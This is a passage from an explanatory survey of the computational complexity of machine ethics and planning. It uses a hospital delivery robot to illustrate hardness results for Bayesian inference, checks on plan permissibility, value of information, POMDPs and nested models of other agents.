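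Choosing the best single action from n takes n queries to the oracle, so the work is linear. C3 takes n(n + 1)/2 queries, which is still polynomial. C4 takes O(2ⁿ) time because the agent has to choose a combination of actions. For example, if the robot can deliver any of four medicines, and some that help on their own are dangerous together, it has 15 combinations to check.

If the order in which the patient takes the medicines also matters, the number of plans rises to 64, with 4 that use one medicine, 12 that use two, 24 that use three and 24 that use all four. As the number of medicines n gets larger, the total grows in proportion to n factorial (n × (n − 1) × … × 1).

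| Number of actions | Best single action | Stenseke's C3 | Best combination | Best ordered plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 10 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 10 | 55 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 20 | 20 | 210 | 1,048,575 | about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ |

If the robot asked a million questions a second, it could find the best combination of 20 medicines in about a second, but finding the best order would take about 200,000 years.

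As at the salad bar, the robot can avoid asking about every combination only if the outcomes follow a pattern, and with medicines they often do. If harm arises only between pairs of drugs, the robot can learn everything it needs about 20 drugs from 20 questions about single drugs and 190 about pairs. Finding the best combination is still NP-hard in general, but the robot no longer needs a million answers from the oracle.

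### Predicting the outcome of one action

Real agents have no causal oracle, so they have to work out outcomes themselves, usually from uncertain knowledge of what causes what. The standard tool is a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which each node is a variable and arrows run from causes to effects. Each node has a table giving its probabilities for every combination of values of its direct causes. A network for the ward might have arrows from "lift sticks" to "dose is late" and from "dose is late" to "patient gets worse".

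The network takes far less space than a complete table of probabilities, which has over a billion entries for 30 true-or-false variables. If no variable has more than three direct causes, each of the network's 30 small tables needs at most eight numbers, for a total of at most 240. To predict the effect of an action, the robot fixes the variable for that action, deletes any arrows leading into it, and computes the probabilities of the variables it needs to predict.

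Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that computing those probabilities exactly is NP-hard. A translation from 3-SAT shows why. A 3-SAT problem asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a formula made of clauses, each of which needs at least one of its three terms to hold. To build the network, toss a fair coin for each of the n variables. Add a node for each clause that is true when the clause holds, and a final node that is true when every clause holds, with a chain of intermediate nodes to keep the tables small. The probability of the final node is then

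P(final node is true) = (number of assignments that satisfy the formula) / 2ⁿ

This probability is greater than zero exactly when the formula has a solution. A fast method for computing probabilities in any Bayesian network would therefore give a fast method for solving 3-SAT, and so for every problem in NP.

This result concerns a different part of the agent's work from C4. With the oracle, each evaluation took no computation, and the difficulty was that the agent had to make too many of them. Without the oracle, even a robot considering only one action may face an NP-hard calculation. Stenseke counts probabilistic causal inference among the sources of intractability for consequentialist machines.

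The robot could instead estimate the probability that the patient gets worse by simulating the next few minutes many times, using random draws from the tables, and counting how often it happens. About 18,000 simulations are enough to estimate a probability to within one percentage point at least 95% of the time, whether there are 20 variables or 20,000. But Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximation with a guarantee is also NP-hard. The two results are consistent because sampling fails in two kinds of case.

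Rare events are one case where simulation can fail. Estimating a value to within a fixed percentage requires distinguishing a probability of zero from one of 1/2ⁿ, which again solves 3-SAT. Suppose the lift carries a 1 in 100,000 risk of a disaster that the hospital scores at −1,000,000. That risk lowers the lift's expected utility by 10, from −1.9 to −11.9, so the robot should now prefer the corridor, at −3. Yet 18,000 simulations would most likely contain no disaster.

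The other failure occurs when the robot observes something unlikely, such as water running out of the lift. It has to discard every simulation in which that didn't happen, and may have almost none left. Dagum and Luby showed that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an error below one half when estimating probabilities given observations. The robot could guarantee an error of at most one half without any calculation by always answering 0.5.

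### Judging a finished plan

A robot might leave planning to other software and use its ethical theory only to approve or reject the resulting plan. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) analyses how hard this check is to compute under six ethical principles. The model contains a set of facts, actions that change those facts, and outside events that happen at set times. The designer assigns a moral value to every action and fact. A plan's value is the sum of the values of the facts that hold at the end.

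For three of the principles, checking whether a plan satisfies them is in *co-NP*, the class of problems for which a "no" answer has a proof that is quick to check. A single counterexample is enough to show that a plan breaks one of these principles.

| Principle | What the check covers | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Act-based rules: no action in the plan is bad in itself | The value attached to each action | Linear in the length of the plan |
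| Do no harm: skipping part of the plan would not have avoided any harm | Every subset of the plan's actions | co-NP-complete |
| No harm as a means to the goal | Every subset of the places where the harmful effect occurs | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect: no bad acts, good aims, no harm as a means, and more good than bad overall | The previous check and four easy ones | co-NP-complete |
| Asimov's first law: no other plan would have avoided any harm | Every alternative plan | PSPACE-complete |
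| Utilitarianism: no reachable state is better | Every reachable state | PSPACE-complete |

Two cases of the trolley problem, in which a runaway tram threatens five people, show how the rules work. In one, a bystander can pull a lever to divert the tram onto a track where it will kill one person instead. In the other, the only way to stop the tram is to push a man off a footbridge into its path. Lindner and his co-authors give pulling the lever a value of 0 and pushing the man a value of −1. The act-based check uses these values, so it permits pulling and forbids pushing. The utilitarian check permits both, because each action saves five people and kills one.

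The do-no-harm check is hard because actions can cause harm jointly. If the robot leaves two trolleys in front of a fire door, skipping either action still leaves the door blocked, so the check must consider skipping both to establish that the robot is responsible. A plan with k actions has 2ᵏ subsets, and the co-NP-completeness proof shows that no algorithm can perform the check in polynomial time in every case, unless P equals NP. Lindner and colleagues call the result "surprisingly hard" and note that earlier work on planning and machine ethics had not addressed it.

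The proof for utilitarianism turns any planning puzzle into a moral judgment. It adds two buttons to the puzzle, each worth one point. The robot can press the first at any time, but the second works only after the robot has solved the puzzle. Pressing the first button and stopping is permissible only if the puzzle has no solution, since otherwise the robot could have scored two points. Judging this one-step plan is therefore as hard as finding out whether an arbitrary planning puzzle has a solution, which is PSPACE-complete.

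Planning puzzles can be this hard because their solutions may be too long to check quickly. With 20 on-off switches, the rules can force the robot to go through every combination of settings in turn, so the shortest solution has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 steps.

A robot that looks only five steps ahead doesn't have to consider such long plans. If the length of rival plans is at most polynomial in the problem's size, any better plan is a short counterexample to the claim that the chosen plan is best. The utilitarian check then becomes co-NP-complete, like the do-no-harm check. Much of the gap in complexity between the two principles in the table therefore comes from putting no limit on plan length.

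### Why the results for rules disagree

Reynolds found duties and consequences equally hard to evaluate, while Lindner and his co-authors found act-based rules far easier to evaluate than consequences. These results can both be right because they concern different kinds of duty. Stenseke and Balkenius, however, call them conflicting and take them as a sign that the subject is poorly understood.

In the model of Lindner and his co-authors, somebody has already decided which actions are bad, so the computer only looks up the answers. If applying a duty instead means considering the same agents, actions and future steps as weighing consequences does, the two theories will require similar amounts of computation. Kant's categorical imperative could be such a duty if a machine applied it by predicting what would happen if everyone acted on the same principle. A machine can apply the rule against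 unlocking the drawer before scanning the wristband without making such a prediction.

An agent can still avoid much of the computation by doing it earlier and storing the result. Stenseke and Balkenius simulated an agent that tried every action in a situation, found the best, and stored it as a rule for the next time. It eventually did as well as an agent that compared the consequences every time, but used a twentieth of the computation. However, the simulation had only ten recurring situations, and the same situation may never occur twice in an open environment.

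The linear-time result also covers only judging plans, not finding them. A robot that must get medicine to the ward without breaking the rules can start by deleting every forbidden action. This leaves an ordinary planning problem, which is PSPACE-complete in general. Rules make the robot's work easy only if it may do nothing when it can't find an acceptable plan. That may be fine for a delivery robot, but not for one that a patient depends on for an emergency dose.

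### Claims that the problem is undecidable

Some writers make the stronger claim that no computer could predict an action's effects, however long it had. In *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, Passamonti (2024) argues that, because of the halting problem, machines that learn their principles from data cannot be moral agents. In his view, a moral agent must be able to reach a new decision in every situation, in time to act on it.

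Passamonti's example is a military drone that has locked onto an enemy airbase when civilians gather near the target. The drone must reconsider, weighing its orders to destroy aircraft against its commitments to limit collateral damage and respect international law. If its calculation never ends, it will continue the strike without having decided to. To rule this out, a "Moral Checking Machine" would have to determine in advance whether the drone's reasoning will finish. Passamonti concludes from Turing's proof that no such machine can exist.

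Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will finish, but his proof does not rule out a checker for Passamonti's drone. The drone strikes by default only because Passamonti made its last decision the fallback. The designer could avoid needing a checker by limiting the drone's computation to two seconds and making it abort the mission if it has not finished by then.

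Passamonti claims that the limit applies to any model with knowledge learned from data, including neural networks. But a standard neural network performs a fixed number of operations on each input, so it always finishes, even if nobody understands how it reached its answer. He also accepts that many of the drone's decisions may be computable. His argument then depends on requiring absolute certainty in all circumstances, a standard that human officers do not meet either.

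Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues proved a theorem that concerns harm directly. They define the *harming problem* as deciding, for any program R and any input D, whether running R on D will harm people. Yampolskiy reproduces their proof, which works by contradiction:

1. Suppose a program called Harm always gives the right answer.
2. Take any program T and input I, and build a new program that first runs T on I and then, if T finishes, harms someone.
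3. The new program harms someone exactly when T halts on I.
4. Harm could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

The proof is sound, but, as Yampolskiy acknowledges, it holds only for arbitrary programs. The program in step 2 is designed to defeat a universal checker, and nobody would use it in a hospital robot. A checker can also be useful without classifying every program correctly. The theorem allows a checker that approves only the programs it can prove harmless and rejects all others, including some harmless ones.

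Stuart Russell, a computer scientist whom Yampolskiy quotes, similarly argues that engineers don't have to work out how to control an intelligent machine that has arrived from outer space, because they can choose what to build. Yampolskiy replies that they probably won't choose with safety in mind. He compares the 10,000 or more people at a leading machine-learning conference with the hundred or so at its safety workshop, assumes that safety researchers are ten times as productive, and estimates a chance of at most about 9% that the first general AI will be designed for safety from the start. He infers a 91% chance of having to deal with an arbitrary program.

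The inference would not follow even if those rough figures were right. A program whose designers neglected safety is still one particular program. It may be very hard to check in practice, but the theorem doesn't cover limits on resources or engineering.

For an agent with a finite list of actions and a fixed horizon, the open question is therefore how long the computation takes. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson argues that this question is not merely practical. He discusses logical omniscience, the assumption in many theories of knowledge that anyone who knows some facts also knows everything that follows from them. Dennett's robot R1D1 was not logically omniscient, since it was still deducing the consequences of its actions when the bomb went off.

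### Worst cases and ordinary cases

The main objection to these hardness results is that they describe worst cases. The network that encodes a 3-SAT formula and the puzzle with a million-step solution were constructed for proofs, and a robot may never encounter anything like them. A simple method could handle every delivery the hospital orders, even if the general problem is PSPACE-complete.

Stenseke recognises that average and best cases matter too, and that approximation can make some intractable problems tractable. He concentrates on exact solutions because moral theories, strictly interpreted, demand the best action. He also points out that someone would have to decide how good an approximation must be. If the best outcome has a moral value of 100, an approximation guaranteed to achieve at least half of that might achieve only 50, which may not be good enough. His conclusion that "perfect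 moral machines are impossible" therefore applies only to machines that must find the best action.

Many moral theories require only that an action be permissible. Stenseke replies that permissibility could be the fixed standard for evaluating behaviour. In computational terms, the robot then has to determine whether some plan is good enough, not which plan is best. This does not help in the worst case, because complexity theorists already state the hard problems in this form. It can help a great deal in ordinary cases, because the robot will find a plan quickly when the standard is low and many plans meet it.

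*Fixed-parameter analysis* gives a more precise answer to the objection by asking which feature of a problem makes it hard. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if some method solves it in time

f(k) × nᶜ

where n is the size of the problem, c is a constant, and k is a feature, or parameter, that may stay small when n is large. The function f can grow as fast as it likes, but it depends only on k. In 2008 the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij proposed this as a better standard than polynomial time for theories of what human minds can compute.

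The do-no-harm check passes this test if the parameter is k, the number of actions in the plan. A program can simulate all 2ᵏ versions of the plan, and each simulation takes time polynomial in the size of the description. A five-step plan needs 32 simulations, however many facts the robot knows about the hospital, while a 40-step plan would need about a trillion.

Bayesian networks have a similar parameter called *treewidth*, which measures how tangled the connections are. A simple chain of causes has a treewidth of 1. With true-or-false variables, exact calculation takes time roughly proportional to n × 2ʷ⁺¹, where n is the number of variables and w is the treewidth. A network with 1,000 variables and a treewidth of 5 requires computing about 64,000 table entries, although its variables have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations of values. Predictions about a large hospital can take little computation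 if most events affect only a few others.

Not every small number helps in this way. In Reynolds's model, the number of histories, Mᴺᴸ, is polynomial in the number of actions M once the number of agents N and the horizon L are fixed, but the exponent is N × L. With three agents and five steps, the exponent is 15, so giving everyone 20 actions instead of 10 multiplies the number of histories by 2¹⁵, or 32,768. Fixed-parameter tractability requires an exponent that doesn't grow with the parameter. Planning has the same difficulty. Christer Bäckström and colleagues showed in 2012 that, under an assumption similar to P ≠ NP, limiting the length of the plan is not enough to make general planning fixed-parameter tractable. The world also needs further structure, such as actions that rarely interfere with one another.

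There is also evidence that low treewidth is close to necessary for efficient exact inference. Johan Kwisthout, Hans Bodlaender and Linda van der Gaag showed in 2010 that, if the exponential time hypothesis is true, no method that must work for any probabilities in a network's tables can handle high-treewidth networks efficiently in general. OpenAI and Anthropic have announced refutations of that hypothesis, and if these hold up, the proof will no longer support this conclusion.

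An engineer can use fixed-parameter results to identify which properties of the robot's world to measure before trusting its predictions, but those properties may not last. On a normal day, a delay in one lift affects only a few deliveries. In a fire, the lifts, doors, staff and patients all affect one another, so the treewidth of the robot's network rises when the robot has the least time to calculate.

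## Proofs about judging and gathering information

A robot that cannot predict an outcome well enough can try to find out more before it acts. It has to judge whether it already knows enough and, if not, which facts to look for.

### What a check is worth

Ronald Howard, one of the founders of decision analysis, gave the standard way of pricing a fact in 1966. The *value of information* is the expected utility of the best choice after learning something, minus the expected utility of the best choice now:

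VOI = Σ P(o) × max EU(a | o) − max EU(a)

Here o is a possible answer, P(o) is its probability, EU(a | o) is the expected utility of action a once the agent has that answer, and "max" is the highest expected utility among the available actions. Information is worth gathering if its value exceeds the utility lost by gathering it.

Suppose the hospital robot is 80% sure that the vial in its drawer holds the right medicine. Delivery scores +10 if the medicine is right and −50 if it is wrong, and waiting scores 0. Delivering now has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−50) = −2, so the robot should wait. A perfect check would let it deliver if the medicine is right and wait otherwise, which raises its expected utility from 0 to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, so the check is worth 8.

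Now suppose the robot has a scanner that is 90% accurate, whether the medicine is right or wrong. The probability of a correct positive scan is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and the probability of a false positive is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. After a negative scan, the chance that the medicine is right falls to about 31%, so the robot waits and scores 0. Delivering only after a positive scan therefore has an expected utility of 0.72 × 10 + 0.02 × (−50) = 6.2, which is the value of the scan.

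Information has value only if some result would change the agent's choice. A scanner that is only 55% accurate is therefore worth nothing, even though it does better than a coin toss. Delivering after a positive scan would have an expected utility of 0.44 × 10 + 0.09 × (−50) = −0.1, so the robot would wait whatever the scan showed.

The robot can use the same arithmetic to decide whether it knows enough to act. Suppose it can make one scan, which is 90% accurate and subtracts 1 from its score. If p is the probability that the medicine is right, the expected score is 0 for waiting, 60p − 50 for delivering at once, and 14p − 6 for scanning first and delivering only if the scan indicates that the medicine is right. The robot should wait if p is below about 43%, deliver without scanning if p is above about 96%, and scan if p is in between.

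No check can be worth more than a perfect one. If calling the pharmacist costs 9 and a perfect check is worth less than that, the robot can decide against calling without estimating how reliable the pharmacist is.

### Choosing among many checks

The robot could also weigh the vial, query the pharmacy's records or ask a nurse. With 20 checks available, it could choose any of 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 sets of checks, including the empty set. Large penalties for checking reduce the number of sets it needs to compare. If each check carries a penalty of 3, the total penalty for any three exceeds the value of perfect information, so a robot that chooses its checks in advance needs to compare only the 211 sets with two checks or fewer. If each carries a penalty of 0.1, the total for all 20 is only 2, which is less than the value of perfect information, so no sets can be ruled out this way.

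A robot that chooses its checks in advance may also waste effort, because the best next check depends on earlier results. Once the robot learns from the records that the pharmacy issued the wrong vial, it has no reason to weigh the vial. To choose as it goes, the robot needs an instruction for every situation it could reach. Each of the 20 checks is either positive, negative or not yet made, which gives 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, situations.

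Engineers often use a *greedy* method instead, which repeatedly makes whichever single check is worth the most. This can fail badly. If the robot has two scanners that are each 55% accurate, a greedy method uses neither, because each is worth nothing alone. But if their errors are independent, two positive scans are enough to justify delivery, and the pair is worth about 0.4.

*Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (Krause and Guestrin, 2014) shows that whether a computer can efficiently find the best observations to make depends on how the facts are connected. Suppose the robot looks after a medicine fridge and has enough battery to read the thermometer at 12 of the 24 hours in a day. There are 2,704,156 ways to choose the hours. If each hour's temperature depends directly only on the hour before, the hours form a *chain*. Once the robot knows the temperature at noon, its morning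 readings add nothing to its forecast for the afternoon. A program can therefore work out the best readings for each stretch of the day once and reuse the results. For n hours and B readings, it needs about n³B/6 evaluations, or roughly 30,000 for the fridge. A similar method finds the best plan when the robot can use each reading to decide when to take the next.

Most other structures are much harder, and describing how hard requires three more complexity classes. *#P* ("sharp P") contains counting problems, such as finding how many assignments satisfy a 3-SAT formula. *PP* contains the corresponding yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than half of all assignments satisfy it. *NP^PP* contains problems that combine a search with a count, such as finding values for some variables so that most assignments of the rest satisfy the formula. NP^PP lies between NP and PSPACE.

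| Structure | Example | Choosing the best set of observations |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | Hourly temperatures in one fridge | Polynomial time |
| Tree with a small, fixed number of branch ends | One supply line that splits between two wards | Polynomial time |
| Naive Bayes model: one hidden fact and many independent clues to it | The identity of a medicine, with many separate checks | PP-hard |
| Polytree: a network with no loops, even ignoring the direction of its arrows | A late dose with several separate chains of causes | NP^PP-complete |
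| Two chains that influence each other | Temperatures in two neighbouring fridges | NP^PP-complete |

The Naive Bayes result is surprising because it shows that deciding what to find out can be hard even when prediction is easy. Naive Bayes models have a treewidth of 1, so given one set of answers, the robot can work out how likely the medicine is to be right with about one multiplication per check. But the value of a set of checks is an average over every combination of answers, and the best action may differ from one combination to the next. Krause and Guestrin proved that computing this value is #P-complete, and that no polynomial-time method can approximate it to within any fixed factor unless P equals NP.

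These are worst-case results. Krause and Guestrin also measured how much worse than an optimal method a greedy one does in practice. They used 19 days of temperature readings from a research laboratory and chose which hours of the day to observe. When they allowed fewer than about half of the 24 possible readings, the optimal methods reduced expected uncertainty by several percent more than the greedy method did. With many readings, the optimal and greedy methods chose almost the same hours. The gap was larger when they used a few expert answers to locate the edges of certain regions of DNA. With six answers, the optimal method's average error was 25% lower than the greedy method's.

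Both tests used chains, where a program can compute the optimum and compare it with the greedy choice. On a large problem with a harder structure, an engineer may be unable to tell how far a greedy robot's choices fall short of the optimum. For two or more linked sensors, Krause and Guestrin suggest optimizing one sensor's schedule at a time and using only the latest reading from each. Extra information never lowers an ideal agent's expected utility, apart from the resources used to gather it, because the agent can always ignore it. Leaving out older readings can therefore underestimate a schedule's value but cannot overestimate it.

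### Planning when the state is hidden

So far the robot has gathered information and then made one decision. More often it acts, observes, and acts again while the world changes. The standard model for this is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. A designer lists the possible states, actions and observations, scores each outcome, and supplies a table that gives, for each state and action, the probability of every combination of next state and observation. The robot sees the observations but not the states. If it can see the states too, the model is a Markov decision process, or MDP.

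An agent in a POMDP keeps a *belief state*, which assigns a probability to each possible state. After taking action a and receiving observation o, it updates its belief b to a new belief b′:

b′(s′) = Σ b(s) × T(o, s′ | s, a) / P(o)

The sum runs over every state s that the agent might have been in. T is the table's probability of observing o and ending in state s′, and P(o) is the total probability of the observation. If the robot is 80% sure that it has the right medicine and its 90% accurate scanner gives a positive result, its new belief is 0.72/0.74, or about 97%. A second positive scan with an independent error would raise that to 99.7%.

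In this model, scanning is an action like any other, so the robot can directly compare a plan that starts with a scan to one that starts with a delivery. Finding the best plan also determines whether the robot knows enough and what it should find out.

A *conditional plan* specifies what to do after every possible series of observations. With two possible observations after each action, a five-step plan must specify one first action, two second actions (one for each observation), then four, eight and 16 actions for the remaining steps, or 31 in total. If each can be any of ten actions, there are 10³¹ possible plans. A sixth step would raise this to 10⁶³.

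At a million plans a second, checking 10³¹ plans would take about 3 × 10¹⁷ years. The robot can avoid comparing whole plans by working back from the last step and picking the best action for each series of observations separately. This works because it can choose what to do after a positive scan without considering what it would have done after a negative one. There are 10⁵ × 2⁴ = 1,600,000 sequences of five actions with an observation between each, which it can search in under two seconds. But each further step multiplies the work by 20, so a ten-step search would take about 59 days.

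Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that planning with partially observed states is PSPACE-complete. Planning here means deciding whether some plan achieves a given expected total score over a horizon at most polynomial in the problem's size.

In this model, an agent that can see the state can plan in polynomial time, even when its actions have random results. It can merge all the histories that lead to the same state, as the robot did in the ward with 1,000 states. When the state is hidden, two histories can end in the same state but leave the agent with different beliefs. A robot that has scanned the right vial should be readier to deliver it than one that holds the same medicine but has not scanned it. The agent may therefore have to plan for as many beliefs as there are histories.

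"Polynomial time" here means polynomial in the number of listed states, which is over a million for a corridor with 20 doors. According to *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems*, either hidden states or a very compact description can make an optimal plan impossible to find in polynomial time. With two possible observations at each step, a 20-step conditional plan written out in full has over a million entries.

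*The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that requiring a plan to have a short description makes the planning problem easier, but not tractable. Finding the best short plan for a finite number of steps is NP^PP-complete, the same difficulty as choosing readings for two linked fridges. Even calculating the expected score of a given short plan is PP-complete.

### Plans without a deadline

A robot that must keep a patient out of danger may have no deadline. Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) proved in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning and Infinite-Horizon Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems* that planning without a deadline can be undecidable. No program can determine, for every planning problem and every threshold, whether some plan has a probability of success above the threshold.

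Their proof adapts an earlier result about *probabilistic finite automata*, simple machines that read a string of symbols and change state at random after each one. No program can determine in every case whether some string makes such a machine finish in an accepting state with a probability above a given threshold. If each symbol stands for an action and each accepting state for a goal, the string is a plan for a robot that can't observe anything. The problem is undecidable even for one particular automaton with seven states and five symbols, because the string can be any length.

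A longer account, *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (2003), states that planning is undecidable when the agent has only probabilistic information about the state and the horizon is infinite or has no fixed end. This holds whether the aim is to maximize the total score, maximize the average score per step, or avoid certain states. It also holds for *discounted* scores, which count for less the later they arrive.

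With discounting, however, only the exact question is undecidable. Suppose the robot can gain or lose at most 10 points at each step, and each step counts for 5% less than the one before. All the steps after step 104 then change the total by less than one point combined. The robot can ignore them, solve a finite problem and get within a point of the best possible score, although the search may take far too long. Madani and colleagues proved that without discounting, approximating the best score is undecidable too.

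Whether a program can solve a planning problem can depend on the goal. Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Computing the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs*, explain that a program can decide whether some plan reaches a target with probability 1, but no program can always approximate the highest achievable probability of reaching it, even to within one third. Some plan with a finite number of steps always comes as close as required to that highest probability, but no program can work out in every case how many steps are enough. If one could, it could approximate the probability by searching all the plans of that length.

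Fijalkow and colleagues also identify a large class of POMDPs for which a program can approximate this probability as closely as required. In this class, an agent that once learns the true state never loses track of it, because each action and observation leaves only one possible next state. The vial belongs to this class if its contents never change, but a patient who may leave his bed unseen does not, because a robot that knows he is there at noon may be unsure an hour later. Their upper limit on the time needed to answer the corresponding threshold question is triply exponential. It grows like 2^(2^(2ⁿ)), which is already about 10⁷⁷ at n = 3.

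These theorems rule out a general planner that can always determine how well an agent could do in any POMDP without a deadline. They still allow a robot to plan one shift at a time, since the number of steps is then fixed.

### When a possibility is missing from the list

All these calculations start with a list of possible states. The robot's list for the vial has two entries, "right medicine" and "wrong medicine". Suppose that, unknown to the robot, the fridge sometimes fails and one vial in ten is spoilt, regardless of its label. A spoilt dose of the right medicine scores −50, the same as a dose of the wrong medicine.

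The robot still calculates that a perfect check of the label is worth 8. The check's true value is only 3.2, since the robot would deliver good medicine 72% of the time and spoilt medicine 8% of the time (0.72 × 10 − 0.08 × 50 = 3.2). If the fridge's temperature record reliably reveals spoilage, checking it as well would raise the expected utility to 7.2, so that check is worth 4. But the robot calculates its value as zero, because nothing in the record would change the probability of either state on the robot's list.

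The statistician Leonard Savage discussed the choice of such lists in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). His example is a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and is about to add a sixth, which may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it first, or throw it away. Savage called a simplified description like this a *small world*. Each of its two states, a good egg and a rotten egg, covers many detailed possibilities that the cook ignores.

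Savage thought it would be absurd to plan for everything in detail, so people have to work with small worlds. He had no general criteria for choosing them and thought the choice might be a matter of judgement and experience. A small world works well if the details it ignores make no difference to the decision. The robot's small world fails because "right medicine" covers both good vials and spoilt ones, which need different actions.

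*Unawareness* of a possibility means never having considered it, which is different from judging it unlikely. If the robot thought spoilage had a probability of 1 in 1,000, repeated evidence could raise that figure through the belief-update formula, but the formula can't assign a probability to an outcome that isn't on the list. The probabilities of "right" and "wrong" always add up to 1, so the robot can become very confident while still missing the danger.

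A designer could add a third state called "something else" and give it a probability of, say, 5%. This would make the robot more cautious, but the designer would also have to say how well each action works in that state and which observations it makes likely. Past surprises might suggest rough figures, but the next surprise may not resemble them.

An observation that fits none of the listed states is a better warning. If the scanner returns a code that the model treats as impossible, P(o) in the update formula is zero and the division fails. This failure shows that the model is wrong, so the robot can stop or ask for help. But a spoilt vial may have a normal label, and then the robot gets no such warning. A planner such as SCOPE, which adds properties to its description as it explores, also needs something to prompt it to add "spoilt".

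### Reasoning without a complete list

An agent can draw some firm conclusions without knowing everything that might have happened. *Physical Reasoning in an Open World* gives the example of a locked duffel bag that an airline loses on its way to Chicago. The bag turns up in Dallas three days later, scuffed but intact and still locked. Its owner doesn't know where it has been but can be sure that the clothes are still inside, though the toothpaste may have burst.

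Zhuoran Zeng and Ernest Davis wrote a program that makes inferences of this kind about a toy world of containers. An agent can carry objects, load and unload containers, put on and remove lids, and tip containers over. The program is given some events, but any number of others may have happened in between. If an object is in an open container at one time, the program does not conclude that it is still there later, because someone may have taken it out. Many planning programs would assume that it had not moved.

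The program draws a conclusion only when it can rule out every event that would make the conclusion false. Under one of its axioms, an object can leave a lidded container only if someone removes the lid. Given that nobody has removed the lid, the program can infer that the object is still inside. The hospital robot could reason the same way about a vial in its locked drawer. Given that nobody has opened the drawer, it could infer that the vial is still there without considering whether there was a fire drill, a spilled bucket or a power cut while it crossed the hospital. One such inference covers an unlimited number of possible histories, so there is no need to search through them.

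This method replaces a list of everything that might happen with a list of the ways one fact can change. The second list is usually much shorter, but it also has to be complete. In the program's toy world it is complete by definition, because the designers chose all six kinds of action and left out the shapes and sizes of objects. A real drawer could have a crack in the back, which such a list might omit. The robot would also need a different axiom, one that mentions the temperature, to establish that the vial was still fit to use.

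Some decisions don't need a complete forecast. *Physical Reasoning in an Open World* also gives the example of a household that boards up its windows before a hurricane without knowing which would break. The hospital robot could likewise keep every vial in an insulated box, which would protect the medicine from a failed fridge, a hot corridor and some causes of heat that nobody had listed.

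## Proofs about modelling other people

A POMDP can represent both a porter and a lift that sometimes sticks as entries in a table of probabilities. The designer might record that the porter enters the doorway 60% of the time when the robot is nearby. Unlike the lift's behaviour, though, the porter's depends on what he expects the robot to do. He may stop if he thinks the robot will keep moving, and carry on if he thinks it will give way. If he first notices the robot when it sounds a chime, his behaviour may change even though nothing has moved.

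### What a table of probabilities leaves out

*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) uses a game to illustrate what an agent loses by treating a person as noise. The agent faces two doors, one hiding a prize worth 10 and the other a tiger worth −100. Listening for a growl has a payoff of −1, and the growl seems to come from the tiger's door 85% of the time. After two growls from the left, the agent is 97% sure that the tiger is there, and opening the right-hand door has an expected utility of about 6.7.

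The game could also have a second player who opens a door on one turn in five, after which the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door. An agent that treats this player as noise is only 95% sure of the tiger's location after the same two growls, and the expected utility of opening the door falls to about 4.8. The agent would do better to listen for the other player too. Doors creak in the two-player version, so silence is good evidence that nobody has opened one and that the first growl still indicates where the tiger is.

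A fixed table also prevents the robot from learning. If the porter gives way a hundred times in a row, the robot still predicts a 60% chance that he will enter the doorway.

### Beliefs about beliefs

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi described an alternative, the *interactive POMDP*, in a 2005 journal paper. The agent's belief assigns a probability to every combination of a physical state and a model of each of the other people. A model can be a simple habit, such as "enters the doorway 60% of the time". It can also give the person beliefs, preferences and the ability to plan, in which case the agent predicts his actions by solving his planning problem.

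The porter's model may include a model of the robot, which may include a model of the porter. A designer builds these nested models up in levels. An agent at level 0 has beliefs about the physical world and treats everyone else as noise. At level 1, the robot considers what the porter believes about the doorway. At level 2, it also considers what he believes about the robot, for instance that it always waits for beds. If the nesting never ends, no program can compute the best action exactly, although a program can get closer with more time. The designer therefore has to choose how many levels to include.

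After every step, the robot must estimate what the porter did, what he saw and how that changed his beliefs. *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning* (2023) explains that this work compounds because inferring someone's beliefs from his movements requires working out what he would plan under each possible belief, and his planning also requires inference.

Solving an interactive POMDP of depth l, with at most M models at each level, requires solving on the order of Mˡ ordinary planning problems. Suppose the robot considers ten models of the nurse and ten of the porter, 20 in all, and each modelled person considers 20 models of the other two parties. At depth 3 there are about 20³ = 8,000 planning problems, each a POMDP that may itself be intractable. A fourth level raises the number to 160,000.

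Each problem also gets bigger, because the robot's belief covers combinations of models. Ten models of the nurse and ten of the porter make 100 pairs, so a ward with 1,000 physical states has 100,000 interactive states. Ten people with ten models each would make ten billion combinations for every physical state.

Ten models per person may be too few. *The Theory of Mind Utility* (Gurney and Marsella, 2026) argues that inferring someone's beliefs means reconstructing what they encountered, in what order, from whom and how credible it was. If the nurse may or may not have witnessed each of ten events, there are 1,024 possible histories, before accounting for the order of events or anything the porter told her.

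Some of this growth is avoidable. *EnigmaToM* (2025), a system for answering questions about characters in stories, keeps one complete record of where things are and one record of each character's view. For ten characters, that makes 11 records, however long the chains of belief are. The paper compares this with recording every chain of the form "Anna thinks that Ben thinks that Carl thinks", which takes 820 records for chains up to three characters long and 5,860 for chains up to four. EnigmaToM's records would help the robot work out whether the nurse knows about the medicine on the table, but not whether the porter intends to give way.

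When the depth of modelling and the number of models are fixed, planning over a finite horizon is usually PSPACE-complete, as it is for an ordinary POMDP. Modelling a few people to a shallow depth can therefore multiply the work several thousand times without putting the problem in a harder complexity class.

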